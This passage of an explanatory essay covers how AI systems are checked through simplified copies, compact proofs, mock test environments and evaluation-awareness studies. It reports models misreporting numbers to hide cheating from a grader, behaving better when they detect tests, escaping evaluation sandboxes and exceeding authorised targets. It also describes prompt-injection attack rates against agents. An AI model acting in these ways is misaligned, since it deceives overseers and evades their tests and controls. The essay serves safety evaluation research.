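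Another copy erred in the opposite direction. A network normally spreads its attention over several tokens, but this one put nearly all of it on a single token, so Friedman and colleagues tried giving all of it to the token with the highest score. This *one-hot* simplification does not depend on any data. The copy matched the network on seen and unseen structures but was slightly more accurate at unseen depths, mainly at the greater ones and in cases where the network's attention was highest on the correct bracket. Suppose, for example, that the correct bracket gets 40% of the attention and two brackets of another type get 30% each. The wrong type then has 60% in total, so the network may predict it, whereas the one-hot copy uses only the correct bracket. A test on unseen structures alone would not have revealed this kind of error, which is more dangerous for anyone who uses a copy to predict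 failures because the copy succeeds on inputs where the network fails.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection experiment with larger transformers, which had four layers of four heads and predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the transformers on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among the characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

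Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which depend mostly on nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. In one model, simplifying a single head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference to agreement, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket.

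The experiments cover only small models and simplify one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit, a group of components that work together, might produce larger differences. They also suggest that fitting the projection to more varied data would close some of the gap, but this requires knowing which kinds of new input to include.

### Proving something about the original from an explanation

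In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) bound the gap between a network and an explanation of it, instead of estimating the gap from samples. They use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. If the explanation leaves something out, they assume that the missing part lowers accuracy as much as possible. A wrong or incomplete explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

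Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were trained from different random starts and averaged 99.92% accuracy. They examined one network closely, found that it uses a simple method, and then confirmed that the others use it too. The network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

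Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this kind, and the second is a record of running that program on a particular network's weights. The record makes up almost all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They devised 102 ways of constructing such a proof and applied them to all 151 networks.

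The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy without requiring an explanation of how the network works, but it would be infeasible for longer sequences.

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, if the network is right on 50, 20, 20, 31, on 50, 7, 7, 31 and on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 50, 20, 7, 31. This is because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 20 and 7 can't push the network's output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. There are at most 64³ combinations of three numbers, or about 262,000.

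The remaining 100 proofs are sub-cubic, meaning they avoid going through combinations of three numbers. They do this by considering parts of the network separately. For example, the program finds the most harmful contribution any last number could make through the direct path and assumes it every time, instead of pairing every possible largest number with every possible last number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy, average of 151 networks |
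|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.349 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic proof, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy, although the network is right on more than 99.9% of sequences.

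The last two rows differ only in how the program combines worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A program that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and −10, which add up to a lower bound of −10, although no single value of y gives that total. The averaging trick moves whatever depends mainly on y from one part to the other before taking the minimum, which gives exactly 0 in this example.

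Gross and colleagues also found that better explanations give better bounds at the same length. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction, the size of the number. The closer a network came to this description, the higher its proven accuracy tended to be. A proof can therefore test an explanation. Researchers more often test explanations by ablation, which means removing the parts that should be unimportant and checking whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues set the part of attention that depends on position to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is good evidence that the part doesn't matter, but it isn't enough for a proof, because another value may give lower accuracy than zero does.

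### How worst cases accumulate

The attention pattern in these networks is the product of four matrices. One direction in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that direction causes little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices first, and never multiplying them out in full, would take less computation. But the proof would then have to cover the case where the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound on the error is so many orders of magnitude larger than the actual error that the guarantee is vacuous.

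The problem grows with the number of layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a formula for it. Let e be the error in the copy's activations at one layer. Suppose that the next layer can multiply a difference by at most K, and that its own simplification adds at most η. Then

next error ≤ K × e + η

With K = 2 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.31 after five and 10.23 after ten. It grows exponentially with the number of layers, as the Grönwall bound does with time.

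Real errors often partly cancel. If 100 independent errors are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof based only on their size must allow for a sum of 1. To use the smaller figure, someone would have to prove that the errors largely cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do, and call such errors "structureless". They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case. These estimates would be more useful, but the error in a bad case could exceed them.

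### How far the proofs scale

Later work has mostly extended compact proofs to other small networks, including some that had learned group operations, a type of algebra problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that two teams had published contradictory explanations of one of these models, both of which looked valid. In 2025, Wilson Wu and co-workers used compact proofs on these networks and showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, but say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

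Having to write a new proof for every model and task has been a practical obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features to reproduce the activations of many layers. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single MLP but vacuous for the whole model.

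Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, and their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of a neuron's total input from all features. Penalising the overlap during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, and to 80% with a reconstruction error about 20% higher. Reducing the overlap makes a proof easier, but a proof for the full model is not yet possible.

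Ladner and Althoff bounded the error of existing copies of GPT-2, one layer at a time. For each layer, they built a continuous set of activations around those that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. They then used a neural network verifier to prove an upper bound on the difference between the layer and its copy across the whole set. This is a uniform error bound like the one for neural abstractions, but it applies only near the chosen sentences. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the bound was below 1 for every number in the activations, which is about as much as paraphrasing changed the activations. The bound was much larger in later layers. A search for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase.

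Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's bound in the objective reduced the bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed active under paraphrase, probably in part because GPT-2 itself is unstable. Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful copy can still lack a feature for something unsafe, so nobody reading its features would notice the danger.

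The guarantee does not yet cover the whole model. Joining the layers into one proof requires every possible output of one layer to lie inside the set that the verifier checked for the next. At layer 6, that set was about five times too small.

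## Simplified environments for testing AI agents

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, so developers who want to know what an AI agent will do usually give it work in a test environment and watch. The test uses the real agent but substitutes a surrogate for everything around it, including its tools, the people it deals with and the effects of its actions.

A mock email server accepts messages but doesn't deliver them. Another language model plays the customer and always replies immediately. A job that would normally involve a week of waiting for approvals takes minutes. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, no money moves, so the agent never has to deal with a complaint.

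In a simplified environment, testers can reset and repeat a run, and they already know the right answer, whereas a real company may take months to find out whether a deleted file mattered. An agent that wipes a mock database harms nobody, as long as the environment is cut off from the outside world. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had reached outside systems that July, although the test's isolation was supposed to prevent this. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

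### From fixed replies to working copies

The simplest test environment uses static mock tools, which return prepared replies regardless of what the agent has already done. An agent might cancel a meeting, check the calendar and find the meeting still there. A stateful simulator avoids this by recording what the agent changes. A full-stack replica goes further and rebuilds the service itself, with its own screens, server software and database.

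*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes replicas of more than 50 services, including Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack, across 14 domains. Seventeen specialists spent over 16,000 hours on the platform. Testers can reset a replica to any saved state, and the same actions always have the same effects. A program then checks the final state, for example for an unauthorised payment. Attacks succeeded in at least 25% of cases against every agent tested, and in almost 60% against the weakest. Agents were easier to manipulate in email and chat than in payment and shopping services.

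Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that these results transfer to the real services because the replicas copy their official interfaces. This is a good reason to think that the agent sees the same buttons and can take the same actions, but a weaker reason to think that a real mailbox would contain similar messages. The platform's designers also optimised the attacks against another agent beforehand, so a success rate of 25% measures how well an agent resists attacks already known to be effective, not how often it would do harm in real use.

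Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *OpenART Arena* that simple environments hide failures. Their scenarios need a median of 97 tool calls, compared with 15 for DTap by their count. They compared a search for failures that changes only the agent's instructions with one that changes the agent's surroundings step by step. The second search succeeded 1.8% to 2.7% more often in simple scenarios and about 17% more often in the most complex ones. Someone who tested only in the simple scenarios would have concluded that changing the surroundings makes little difference.

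The same experiments covered 15 agent programs, each with five language models. The choice of program explained a further 7.6% of the variation in attack success after accounting for the model and its ability to do the tasks. A company that tests a model in its own laboratory software but sells it inside a different program has therefore simplified the agent as well as the environment.

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the environment real by letting agents search the live web and adding a single unreliable page to the genuine results. Across 300 test cases, 17 language models and three designs of search agent, the highest rate of unsafe answers was 90.5%. The researchers also checked whether anything similar happens without a planted page. Of 8,933 highly ranked search results, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. Turning search on changed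 an agent's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. These results show that situations like the one tested do arise in use, but not how often a page as misleading as the planted ones turns up.

### Learned cyber agents and the order of turns

Some agents learn all their behaviour in a simplified environment, so its flaws can affect both the agent and the test. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, such as training a program to defend a network. Twelve papers (18.2%) used contrived or oversimplified environments, 15 (22.7%) made some effort to be realistic, and 39 (59.1%) were realistic enough. Two reviewers judged every paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true share of unrealistic environments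 may be higher.

The review also found ten papers with assumptions that would prevent anyone from using the agent in practice. McFadden and colleagues note that such assumptions, like perfect knowledge of a network's state, make a problem tractable for research. They are tractability assumptions in Hindriks's sense.

One of the review's own experiments shows how much a small simplification made for convenience can affect an agent's score. In a simulated network of 13 computers, an attacker and a defending agent take turns, although a real network has no turns. The defender's best possible score is zero. Agents trained to move before the attacker averaged −17.2 when tested in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The scores of agents trained to move second dropped much less when the order changed, from −15.8 to −21.0. A reader who saw only the −17.2 would not have guessed that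 it depended on a turn order chosen to make the simulation run.

Another experiment compared two programs that look for security flaws in websites. The first trained only on sites that do not filter what visitors type, and the second trained on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered sites. On unfiltered test sites, the first found 88.7% of the flaws and the second found 88.5%, so the easy test showed almost no difference between them. On filtered sites, the first found 29.8% and the second 41.1%. The confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap a little, so the difference between the programs is less certain than the large drop in both programs' results.

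### What a failure or a pass proves

A test environment is an over-approximation only if it includes every situation the agent might meet in use. Even an environment that replicates 50 services leaves out thousands of others, along with outages, half-finished software updates and customers who change their minds. It may also contain situations that never occur in use, such as a cancelled meeting that stays in the calendar. So even if someone could check the environment exhaustively, proving that the agent behaves correctly there would not prove that it does so in use, and a failure found there might never occur in use.

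The test environment also usually doesn't represent typical use. Designers choose situations likely to make the agent fail, since a thousand ordinary requests to book a meeting room would teach them little. Suppose a search agent gives an unsafe answer to 90% of queries that return a seriously misleading page, and one real query in 1,000 returns such a page. These pages would then cause unsafe answers to 0.09% of real queries. The 90% figure is a useful measure of how well the agent handles misleading pages, but it would be 1,000 times too high as an estimate of how often they cause unsafe answers in real use.

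An agent's failure in a simplified environment proves that it can act that way, but the failure matters for real use only if the agent could meet similar enough inputs in deployment. Otherwise, the failure resembles a spurious counterexample, one that occurs in a simplified model but not in the original system. An engineer can check a suspected spurious counterexample against the original equation, but someone testing an agent can only judge whether the scenario is plausible.

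People can also wrongly dismiss a real failure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes how peralice skimmed some runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's account was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, which was enough to hide what the code did.

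A pass proves less than a failure, because the test may be one that no agent could fail. To remove such tests, Dong and colleagues ran each case with a baseline agent and kept it only if the agent produced the unsafe result with the planted page and did not produce it without the page. This filter may also remove some cases that the baseline agent handles well but other agents would fail.

A comparison with an older model can serve the same purpose. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The older model's result shows that a model can fail the test, which makes the newer model's pass informative. How informative depends on the number of runs, since no failures in 100 runs would still be compatible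 with a failure rate of 3%. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### No failures in 3,000 runs

Suppose that an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without failing. If its true failure rate in the test environment is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which is below 5% for any p above about 0.1%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of runs.

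The runs have to be independent. If the testers ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the 3,000 runs amount to only 30 observations, and the limit is 9.5%.

So far the limit applies only to the test environment. One way to extend it to deployment uses the total variation distance δ between the situations in the test and those in use, which limits how much any event's probability can differ. If the agent reacts to the same situation in the same way in both, then

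failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in test + δ

With δ = 0.02, the limit is 2.1% after 3,000 runs. Ten times as many runs reduce it only to 2.01%, and no number of runs can bring it below 2%.

Another way is to limit a ratio. Suppose that no situation is more than M times as common in use as in the tests. Any situation that leads to failures in use then also occurs in the tests, at least 1/M times as often. It follows that

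failure rate in use ≤ M × failure rate in test

Statisticians call the largest such ratio a bound on the density ratio. The table compares the two limits.

| Runs without failure | Limit in test | Limit in use, δ = 0.02 | Limit in use, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.001% | 0.003% |

The ratio is better suited to tests that deliberately include dangerous situations more often than they occur in use. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is risky in use but half of the tests are risky, and that the tests otherwise match use. Then δ is 0.499, and the first formula gives a limit of 50%. But ordinary situations make up 99.9% of use and 50% of the tests, so no situation is more than twice as common in use as in the tests. M is therefore 2, and the limit based on the ratio is 0.2%.

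The weakness of this method is that M becomes infinite if even one situation occurs in use but never in the tests. Testers can set such situations aside if they can show that these make up at most a share u of use. The limit is then u + M × the failure rate in test. For u = 0.5% and M = 3, the limit is 0.8% after 3,000 runs and 0.53% after 30,000. Most of this limit is u, and more runs in the same environment provide no evidence about u.

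Nobody can look up δ or M, but there is a way to check whether a small value of δ is believable. Suppose someone reads a transcript and has to guess whether it comes from a test or from real use. At any threshold of suspicion, the share of tests they flag can exceed the share of real transcripts they flag by at most δ. Their AUROC is therefore at most

1 − (1 − δ)²/2

For δ = 0.02, the highest possible AUROC is 0.52, hardly better than guessing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best AUROC among nine leading language models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. Ignoring sampling error, δ must have been at least 0.42 overall and 0.68 for agents. Those transcripts covered many kinds of task, and an environment designed to match one product could come much closer to real use. Still, a δ of 0.68 would make the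 limit on the failure rate 68%, which is too high to be of much use.

### When the agent notices the test

Both formulas assume that the agent reacts to the same situation in the same way, and a "situation" has to include every clue the agent can perceive. If something in each test reveals that it is a test, no test situation occurs in use, so δ is 1, M is infinite, and neither formula gives a guarantee.

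Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an early example from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted an odd passage into its text to check whether it was paying attention. In October 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. That month, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios involving crimes such as blackmail. The company explained that the model recognised the scenarios as tests so often that its behaviour there was probably not representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment at all for a similar reason.

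The newest figures for evaluation awareness are high. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal state review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort. The two developers' models faced different tests, so we cannot tell from these figures which is more aware.

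cheema objects that the 43% says little about how far to discount the audits, because Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that noticed a test might have acted more carefully than usual, or more recklessly because it thought nothing was at stake. The objection seems right. To correct a failure rate, one needs the size and direction of the effect as well as how often it occurs.

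The cleanest way to measure the effect is to change only what the agent believes about the test. peralice took a task that Claude models often cheat on and added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. If the Fable 5.2 result held in other environments, an obvious benchmark could understate that model's cheating by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison covers one environment. The two versions also differed enough that a correction measured on one model may not apply to the next.

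*SayDo* (2026) tested whether models controlling robots behave differently when they suspect a test. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and in 6% of episodes in which they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction.

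This comparison is weaker than peralice's because nobody controlled which episodes made the model suspect a test. A glaring hazard might make a model both suspect a test and refuse to act, in which case the suspicion would not have caused the refusal. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, decided that it was probably supposed to pour the liquid, and poured it. It is hard to say whether it would have done so in a real laboratory, so awareness of being tested can make a failure as difficult to interpret as a pass.

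*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites other experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. It adds that three things are partly independent: whether a model detects a test, whether it changes its behaviour as a result, and whether it has an internal representation of the test that researchers can adjust. Awareness of being tested can also raise scores on tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and uncovered its protected answers.

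A model that does not mention the test may still have noticed it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested. *SayDo* found no sign of awareness in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The robot tasks may have seemed more genuine than the audits, or the summaries may have omitted any suspicion of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, linear probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Like other probe results, this does not show whether the models act on the distinction.

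### More realistic tests and replayed conversations

One response is to remove the clues that reveal a test. Which clues matter seems to depend on the model. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that smaller models react more to a prompt's format and larger ones more to its context. Rewriting multiple-choice questions as ordinary requests may therefore hide the test from a small model, but a large one may still detect it from an implausible detail, such as a new employee having the password to every account.

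*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several attempts to make test environments more convincing. Researchers have given the language model that runs the audit a product's real system prompts and tool definitions, so that the agent being tested receives what it would receive in deployment. The auditing model can also use more computing time to draft each message, get feedback and revise it.

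To measure progress, researchers check whether an agent suspects it is being tested because the simulation is poor or because of the task itself. They ask the auditing model to recreate a harmless real conversation. If the agent still suspects a test, the simulation must be at fault, because the task is ordinary. They also ask the agent to tell transcripts of audits from transcripts of real use. If it can only guess, it is at least not reacting to differences it can report, though the environment may still lack many situations from real use.

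Developers can build tests from records of real use instead of imitating it. A method called LURE replays an agent's real working session and adds a test request at the end. In a deployment simulation, developers remove identifying details from real conversations, cut them off partway and let the new model write the next response. Models suspect a test in these simulations about as rarely as they do in real traffic. OpenAI used deployment simulation with GPT-6 Astra, and its system card includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on the company's internal traffic on Codex, its coding agent.

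Replay lowers δ, but dangerous situations stay as rare as they are in real use. If one conversation in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, then 3,000 replays will contain about three such opportunities. A model that would misuse half of such opportunities has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. Developers can search their records for more risky conversations, but only if they know what to look for and the risk has come up before. The records also come from people using an older model, and users may give a more capable model different tasks.

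Some developers change the agent instead of the environment. Anthropic, for example, tried inhibiting Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of being evaluated. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But customers use the unaltered model, and the inhibition may affect more than the model's ability to recognise tests. The altered model's behaviour is evidence about the original only to the extent that the two would act alike when neither detects a test.

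Replay has a similar limit once an agent starts to act. The recording contains the outputs that real tools returned for the old agent's commands. If the new agent runs a different command, the recording has no output for it, and someone has to supply a mock one.

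## The dispute over verified world models for advanced AI

Mock offices and replayed conversations can make a test more realistic, but passing it still doesn't prove that a system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of very capable AI systems should have to provide safety assurances closer to those engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear plants. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Abate, who co-developed neural abstractions. They think testing alone can't give enough assurance, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds and an AI system might recognise the test.

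Their proposal has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The guarantee has the form "in this model, the probability of violating the specification is at most p". The world model is a surrogate for the real world, so the guarantee applies there only if the model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. If feasible, the model should also over-approximate those effects.

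The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier checks each of its outputs and lets through only those it can show to be safe. For example, if an AI that runs a power grid proposed a schedule for the next hour, the verifier would check the schedule instead of the AI's billions of weights. Because the weights don't need to be verified, the proposal avoids one objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), which correctly points out that even small language models are far too large for verification tools.

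### Ranges instead of predictions

Nobody can predict exactly how much electricity a town will use in the next hour, but a world model can give a range of possible values without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to check every value in the range. A model can also give a range for a probability, called an imprecise probability.

Suppose the AI proposes to run two generators with a combined output of 105 megawatts, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a shortage. The engineers are sure that demand will be between 80 and 100 megawatts, and that each generator has a 0.1% to 0.4% chance of failing during the hour. The verifier uses the worst value in each range. The two generators together can meet demand of 100 megawatts, but the town runs short if either fails. The chance of at least one failure is at most 0.4% + 0.4%, or 0.8%, even if the failures are not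 independent. The schedule therefore passes without an exact forecast of demand.

If the engineers can say only that demand will be between 80 and 120 megawatts, then in the worst case it is certain to be 120. The upper limit on the chance of a shortage is then 100%, so the guarantee is vacuous even though the model is still sound. If the engineers also have good evidence that demand exceeds 100 megawatts at most 0.1% of the time, the limit falls to 0.9% and the schedule passes again. The verifier did the same arithmetic each time, and the evidence about the town made the guarantee useful.

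### Can anyone build a model that is both sound and useful?

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Smith made a similar point about models and the world in 1985, but a model for advanced AI might have to include much more than the radar station and the moon in Smith's example.

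Other critics add that biology and society have no complete set of rules that a computer could use to predict an action's consequences. In 2022, scientists simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with complete rules, someone would have to measure the body's starting state. To judge whether a chatbot's reply will mislead people, a model would need to predict who might repeat it and in what context, since even a true statement can mislead.

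Supporters accept that no model will be exact, but argue that it only has to be sound. Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring machines that make DNA to order to prove their products safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters reply that a virus can be shown to be harmless without simulating an illness, by checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of a human cell and showing that none can get the virus inside. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, because a cautious model raises false alarms.

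The check does simplify the problem, but it requires a proven upper limit on how strongly two proteins can interact, which a prediction model with good average accuracy doesn't provide. It also covers only infection, and a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest option, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That is much easier to verify, but it doesn't protect against unlisted ones.

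Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people with a whole set of possible behaviours. This works well when physical limits are enough to prove safety. For example, if nobody in a warehouse moves faster than three metres a second, the designers of a robot can prove, without any psychology, that it cannot touch a person in the next two seconds if it stays more than six metres from where that person is now.

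Suppose instead that a chatbot must never talk anyone into giving away their savings. No physical limit stops a reader from doing so after any message, so a verifier that checks the worst case would reject every message, even "good morning". It could approve a message only if the world model excluded some reactions, and psychology has no established law for determining which reactions are impossible for every reader. Some supporters now agree that the approach is unsuited to chatbots, and recommend it for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains.

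Critics are frustrated that advocates often cite general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but cite narrow applications to argue that they are feasible. The complaint seems fair. Supporters reply that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, especially for critical infrastructure. They might, but verifying systems such as a power grid would not make a persuasive chatbot safer.

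### Short horizons and backup controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI system's plan for a limited time only, then checking again. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step for the power grid is one minute and ε is 0.0001, the lower bound on the probability is 99.4% for an hour but only 36% for a week. Verifying a new plan every hour doesn't by itself improve the weekly bound, because 168 hours at 99.4% each give the same 36%. Hourly verification helps if fresh measurements make the model more accurate, or if someone discovers an error before it does harm.

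ε also has to hold for the plans that the AI actually proposes. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find one that passes because of a mistake in the model, much as the game-playing agent exploited its learned simulator. A sound range doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every plan.

A runtime monitor can check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup controller. The designers can then verify that the AI never takes the system to a state from which the backup could not recover, which is easier than verifying permanent safety. On the grid, the backup might disconnect factories that have agreed to it in advance. A plan would pass verification only if, after its next step, disconnecting those factories could still prevent a blackout.

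The same design is much harder to apply to conversation. A reader may act on a message weeks later, so a check that covers only the next minute misses most of the possible harm. The monitor may have nothing to observe in the meantime, and a backup controller cannot make the reader forget the message.

### Does every approach need a world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that doubts about world models apply to every method of making AI safe, because all of them rest on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. In a formal model, those beliefs are at least written down where regulators and the public can challenge them. The limits that testers calculate for failure rates, for example, do depend on assumptions about how well the tests match real use. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and Hatfield-Dodds could accept the whole reply and still think that exposing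 doubtful assumptions takes less work with a list of threats.

The reply is convincing for a grid, because engineers can compare a stated range for demand with years of records. It is less convincing for persuasion, where stating the assumption mainly shows that nobody has good evidence for it, which is useful to know but doesn't provide a guarantee.

A bolder argument in the proposal is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must live in a world predictable enough to model. This does not quite follow, because the AI could succeed by choosing plans whose results are easy to predict. To approve useful plans, a verifier would have to predict their effects too, even where that is harder. The AI's own knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read.

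### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has backed a test of these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

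In November 2025, ARIA abandoned an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who co-authored the 2024 proposal, now directs the programme and adds in its revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

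None of these reasons is a failure of the mathematics, but the programme will now produce less evidence on the most disputed question, whether anyone can build sound and useful models of complicated physical and social systems. ARIA let the first-round projects finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. This work is preparation for a guarantee about a working supply chain, which the team has not yet produced. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theory teams, some of them still active, whose long-term goal is a language for over-approximation in many fields. Ammann wants the language to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities.

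### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Progress on software has been much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Its authors include Gross and Agrawal, who had earlier worked on compact proofs for small transformers. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it could prove anything.

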